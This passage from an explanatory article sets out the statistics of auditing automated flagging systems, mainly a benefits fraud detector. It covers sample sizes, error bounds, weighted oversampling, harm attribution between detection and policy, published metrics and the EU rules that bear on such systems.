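The auditor draws one random sample from the flagged cases and another from the unflagged ones. For the flagged sample, the usual formula gives the size:

cases needed = PPV × (1 − PPV) × (1.96 ÷ margin of error)²

The auditor needs about 330 flags to estimate a PPV near 31% with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. A sample of 400 reduces the margin to about 4.5 points.

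If reviewers find no errors in n random cases, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 3/n. This is because the chance that all n cases are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ when the true error rate is p, and that chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates that a limit of 1% takes 299 clean cases. Each error found raises the number of cases needed.

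| Errors found | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 473 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 628 |

An auditor who planned for 299 cases and found one error would have to check 174 more, and the plan should allow for that. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing software that controls machines, gives figures for a looser standard. Showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two.

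Clean results are also weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. Kaur compares two hypotheses about how often an AI model gives harmful answers, with one rate half the other. After 520 clean tests, the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5% fall by a factor of about 14, while the odds that it is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by a factor of only 1.3.

### Oversampling the likely cases

Random sampling works badly for rare targets. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 contains one target on average. To estimate the prevalence to within a fifth of its true value, the auditor needs to find about 100 targets, which would mean checking nearly 100,000 random cases. The alternative is to check likely cases more heavily and then correct for having done so:

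weight of a case = its group's share of the population ÷ its group's share of the sample

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-on packages for AI agents. Only 11.5% of the packages contained scripts, but the researchers made these 40% of their sample because scripts can hide particular kinds of flaw. They corrected for this by counting each package with scripts as 0.115 ÷ 0.40 = 0.29 of a package and each package without scripts as 0.885 ÷ 0.60 = 1.48 packages.

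An auditor can easily overdo this. Suppose 80 of the agency's 100 missed frauds are among the 5,000 unflagged claims with the highest scores, the other 20 are scattered among the remaining 92,120, and the auditor can check 2,000 claims.

| High-scoring claims checked | Other claims checked | Frauds found, on average | Typical error in the estimate of 100 missed frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 (plain random sample) | 1,897 | 2 | 69 |
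| 700 | 1,300 | 11 | 43 |
| 1,500 | 500 | 24 | 62 |

The last design finds the most frauds but is still hardly better than random sampling. Each of its 500 ordinary claims represents 184 claims, so finding one fraud among them would raise the estimate of missed frauds from about 80 to about 264. Nine times in ten, the auditor would find none and report about 80, with no sign that any frauds were missing from the count. The best design uses Neyman allocation, which makes the number of checks in each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by the standard deviation of the outcome within it. Here that means checking about 630 high-scoring claims and 1,370 others.

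Pinterest's system addresses the same problem by sampling posts in proportion to their views and a risk score, while keeping a minimum chance of selection for every post. When staff set it up for a new rule, they try to find as many violations as possible while keeping the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted cases that would give the same precision, above a set level.

Neyman allocation requires a guess at the rates, which can come from a pilot sample. Farahat used a pilot of 350 job postings. The pilot estimate was that missed postings caused 91% of the bias, with an interval from 58% to 99%, so the remaining checks went to unflagged postings. But a pilot can be too small to show where further checks should go. In a simulation where misses caused only 12% of the bias, a pilot of 400 gave an estimate of 45%, and the rule for allocating checks could only split the next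 round between the flagged and unflagged groups. With 1,500 records, the estimate fell to 21%, and the rule correctly chose the flagged group.

### Label some cases twice

Dobi and colleagues calculate that at 0.1% prevalence, a labeller who wrongly marks 0.1% of innocent cases produces about as many false positives as true ones. Reviewers with the 99% specificity assumed earlier would produce ten times as many false positives.

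A second reviewer, working from a different source, should read every claim that the first one labelled as fraud, which is about 30 of the auditor's 2,000 unflagged claims. The second reviewer should also read a random share of the others, but this will rarely turn up a fraud that the first reviewer overlooked, because the whole sample probably contains only one. Slipping in some past cases of proven fraud is a better test of whether reviewers recognise fraud.

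Any remaining errors call for the statistical correction for label error described earlier, applied separately to flagged and unflagged cases. The separation matters when real cases are rare. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searched police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, treated the correction as meaningless at a prevalence near one in a thousand. It applied the correction only to reports picked out by a keyword filter, about 78% of which were real cases, and used a separate sample to estimate what the filter had missed.

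Some cases will stay unclear, so the auditor should calculate the error rate twice, once leaving them out and once counting them all as errors. *Agent Skills in the Wild* found flaws in 26.1% of packages the first way and 29.9% the second.

### Estimate the rates, with intervals

Suppose the auditor checks 400 flags and finds 125 frauds, which scales up to 900 frauds among all 2,880 flags. From the 700 high-scoring and 1,300 other unflagged claims, the auditor estimates that the system missed 100 frauds.

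| Measure | Calculation | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 125 ÷ 400 | 31% | 27% to 36% |
| Prevalence | (900 + 100) ÷ 100,000 | 1.0% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| Sensitivity | 900 ÷ (900 + 100) | 90% | 82% to 98% |
| False-positive rate | 1,980 ÷ 99,000 | 2.0% | 1.9% to 2.1% |

These intervals assume the final labels are right. If the auditor corrects for reviewers' errors using estimated error rates, the intervals have to be wider.

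The sensitivity is the least certain figure, although it took five times as many checks as the PPV. The interval for the PPV includes 33%, the break-even point between suspending every flagged payment and ignoring every flag, so 400 checks can't show which of those two is worse. That would take roughly 1,150 checks. The agency doesn't need to know, because calling first costs less than suspending at once unless the PPV is above 78%, and the sample easily rules that out. Auditors can save a lot of work by asking which decision depends on a figure before doing more checks to make it more precise.

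### Write down the reference policy first

Changing the reference policy moved the agency's share of the harm from zero to more than half, so an auditor who chooses the policy after seeing the results can unintentionally bias the verdict. Before drawing any sample, the auditor should write down the reference policy, the information it assumes and what it would have cost, and give a dated copy to someone outside the audit. The document should also list the contributors, because dividing "identification" into smaller parts changes the shares too.

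The agency and its caseworkers need separate reference policies. Liu and colleagues also suggest a comparison with the *bureaucratic counterfactual*, which is what the office would do without the system. That is often a manual rule or staff discretion, which also leads to mistakes.

If nobody has used the reference policy, its error rates are guesses. The agency could replace them with measurements by calling randomly chosen flagged claimants before any suspension. About 360 calls would reach roughly 250 honest people, enough to estimate to within 5 percentage points the share of them whom the callers clear. Liu and colleagues note that such experiments are costly and sometimes ethically difficult. This one is easier to defend than most because the people in it get more protection than other flagged claimants.

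### Repair each stage, in both orders

The calculation requires the total harm under both the actual and the reference policy, each with the original flags and with correct flags, for four totals in all. For the agency, the harm attributed to the policy was −2,000 when the flags were corrected first and 12,060 when the policy was corrected first.

Sampling error matters much less than this choice. With the samples above, the total is 21,800, give or take about 2,100, mostly because the number of missed frauds is uncertain. The 12,060 is more precise because the frauds that the detector missed cost the same under both policies and cancel out. Its range is about 10,900 to 13,200 if the callers' error rates are known. Checking more cases would narrow these ranges but would not close the gap between −2,000 and 12,060. An audit that reported only one order with a narrow interval would make its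 result look far more certain than it is.

The auditor should also run the calculation with a realistic repair, such as halving the false flags.

### What to publish

The report should open with the total harm, then give the range of the split between wrong flags and decisions across both orders and across the reference policies named in advance. Four more measures let outsiders follow a system over time. The next table shows them for the benefits agency as it is now, after a policy change, and after a detector change.

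| Measure | Suspend at once | Call first | Suspend at once, half the false flags | Stage it informs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags per true target flagged | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 | Identification |
| Wrongful actions per 1,000 flags | 688 | 138 | 524 | Mostly policy |
| Wrongful actions per true target found | 2.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | Both together |
| Missed targets | 100 | 145 | 100 | Detector (100) and check (45) |

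The number of flags per true target depends on the detector, the records and the choice of whom to screen, not on the rule for acting on flags. The number of wrongful actions per 1,000 flags depends mainly on that rule but also falls when the flags improve, so an audit should report both measures. The number of wrongful actions per true target found is closest to what the public wants to know, which is how many innocent people are harmed for each guilty person caught. The audit should also count missed targets separately by stage, because a detector that never flagged a fraud needs a different fix from a check that wrongly cleared one.

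HMRC's published figures for its first rollout give about 2.5 flags per ineligible claimant, 608 wrongful suspensions per 1,000 flags and 1.5 wrongful suspensions per ineligible claimant found. No one can calculate how many ineligible claimants the rollout missed, because no one checked the claimants without a match. Roseville had 3.4 flags per correct reading and, by the police account, no wrongful stops from misreads. Publishing the raw counts as well lets others recalculate the results with their own harm values.

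The audit should also report all of these results by group. A small sample is enough to detect a difference as large as the one between Northern Ireland and the rest of the UK in HMRC's first rollout, where 140 cases would have estimated the Northern Irish figure to within about 5 percentage points. Smaller differences need more cases, about 350 from each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70%, so small groups may need oversampling. Auditors can use one weighted sample for many breakdowns, as Pinterest does, if they record each case's group and chance of selection.

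### When nobody knows the prevalence

Operators often object that they don't know how common their targets are. The sampling above is one answer. Another is to report results over a range, and the agency's example suggests that the range can be wide without making the audit useless. If the detector and the callers keep their error rates, the least harmful of three rules depends on prevalence as follows:

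| Prevalence | Least harmful rule |
|---|---|
| Below 0.37% | Ignore the flags |
| 0.37% to 7.2% | Call first |
| Above 7.2% | Suspend at once |

An agency that knows only that between 0.5% and 5% of claims are fraudulent knows enough to choose phone calls. If that range crossed a boundary between two actions, the agency would need to measure prevalence more precisely. An agency that suspends on every flag without estimating prevalence is acting as though at least 7.2% of claims were fraudulent.

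### When every party met its specification

Splitting error by stage can also help people escape responsibility. The vendor delivered the 90% sensitivity and 2% false-positive rate it promised, and the caseworkers followed the procedure by suspending every flagged payment. They can each blame the other for the 1,980 honest people whose payments were suspended. Something similar happened at Kenwood High School, where Omnilert and the school district both maintained that the technology had worked as intended.

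The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that automation tends to disperse accountability because nobody seems to have made the decision. Automation can also remove the person a claimant would once have told about a wrong record, and so remove an easy way to find errors.

The remedy is to publish the total next to every split and to make one named person in the agency responsible for it. Contracts could also limit wrongful suspensions per fraud found across the whole chain. The two parties would have broken such a limit here, even though they met their separate targets.

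### Cause and responsibility

The split measures how much harm fixing each stage would have prevented. Blame also depends on what people knew, what they could have done and what they owed to those affected. The Shapley average assigns about two thirds of the harm to identification, but an agency that knew two in three of its flags were wrong, and could have paid for phone calls, may be responsible for all of it.

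Calls would have prevented 1,584 of the 1,980 wrongful suspensions. It seems fair to blame the agency for those 1,584 and to expect it to compensate all 1,980, since it chose to run a scheme that was bound to hurt some honest people.

Police in Los Angeles replied that an operator shouldn't answer for records that other organisations failed to update. That is reasonable if the operator had no way to check them. But an operator that could check was usually the last party able to catch the error before someone got hurt, and it can still try to recover the cost from whoever kept the record.

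### What European law asks

The EU's AI Act divides duties along similar lines for systems it classes as high-risk, which include those that public authorities use to grant or withdraw benefits. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers, who develop the systems, must keep accuracy at an appropriate level throughout a system's life and declare that accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. The article doesn't prescribe the metrics, so a provider could apparently declare an overall accuracy of 97.9% without giving the PPV.

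The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out duties at both stages for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. To the extent that deployers control the input data, they must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative. That requirement suits training-style data better than a list of stolen cars, where what matters is whether each entry is current. Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation and keep its logs for at least six months, which may be too short for an audit. Police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects based solely on a match from searching recorded images for a face or other biometric trait. Neither article sets a limit on wrongful actions.

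These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that the European Union adopted in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as benefits and biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. It also postponed the requirement that two people confirm a biometric match. Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The amendment also lets providers and deployers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data would not be enough, and must delete the sensitive data afterwards. This permission makes results by group easier to produce but doesn't make them mandatory.

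The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on liability for defective products counts software as a product. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while older ones stay under the 1985 rules. When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them, and the one that pays can then pursue the others. A manufacturer's liability isn't reduced because someone else's act contributed to the damage. If the Toledo plate misreading had happened in the EU with a product covered by the directive, and a court had found the reader defective, the supplier could not have reduced what it owed the driver for the dog bite by arguing that the officer should have compared the plates. The split between stages would matter only when the companies divided the compensation among themselves.

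The directive also gives companies a reason to keep good logs. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the defendant can rebut the presumption.

The directive, however, offers little help with most of the harms discussed here. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of personal data, so a family that only goes without its benefit for two months has no claim under it. It applies to manufacturers, importers and others in the supply chain, but not to an agency that just uses the software. An agency that builds a system for its own use counts as a manufacturer, but one that buys a detector and suspends everyone it flags would be liable only under other national law, if at all.
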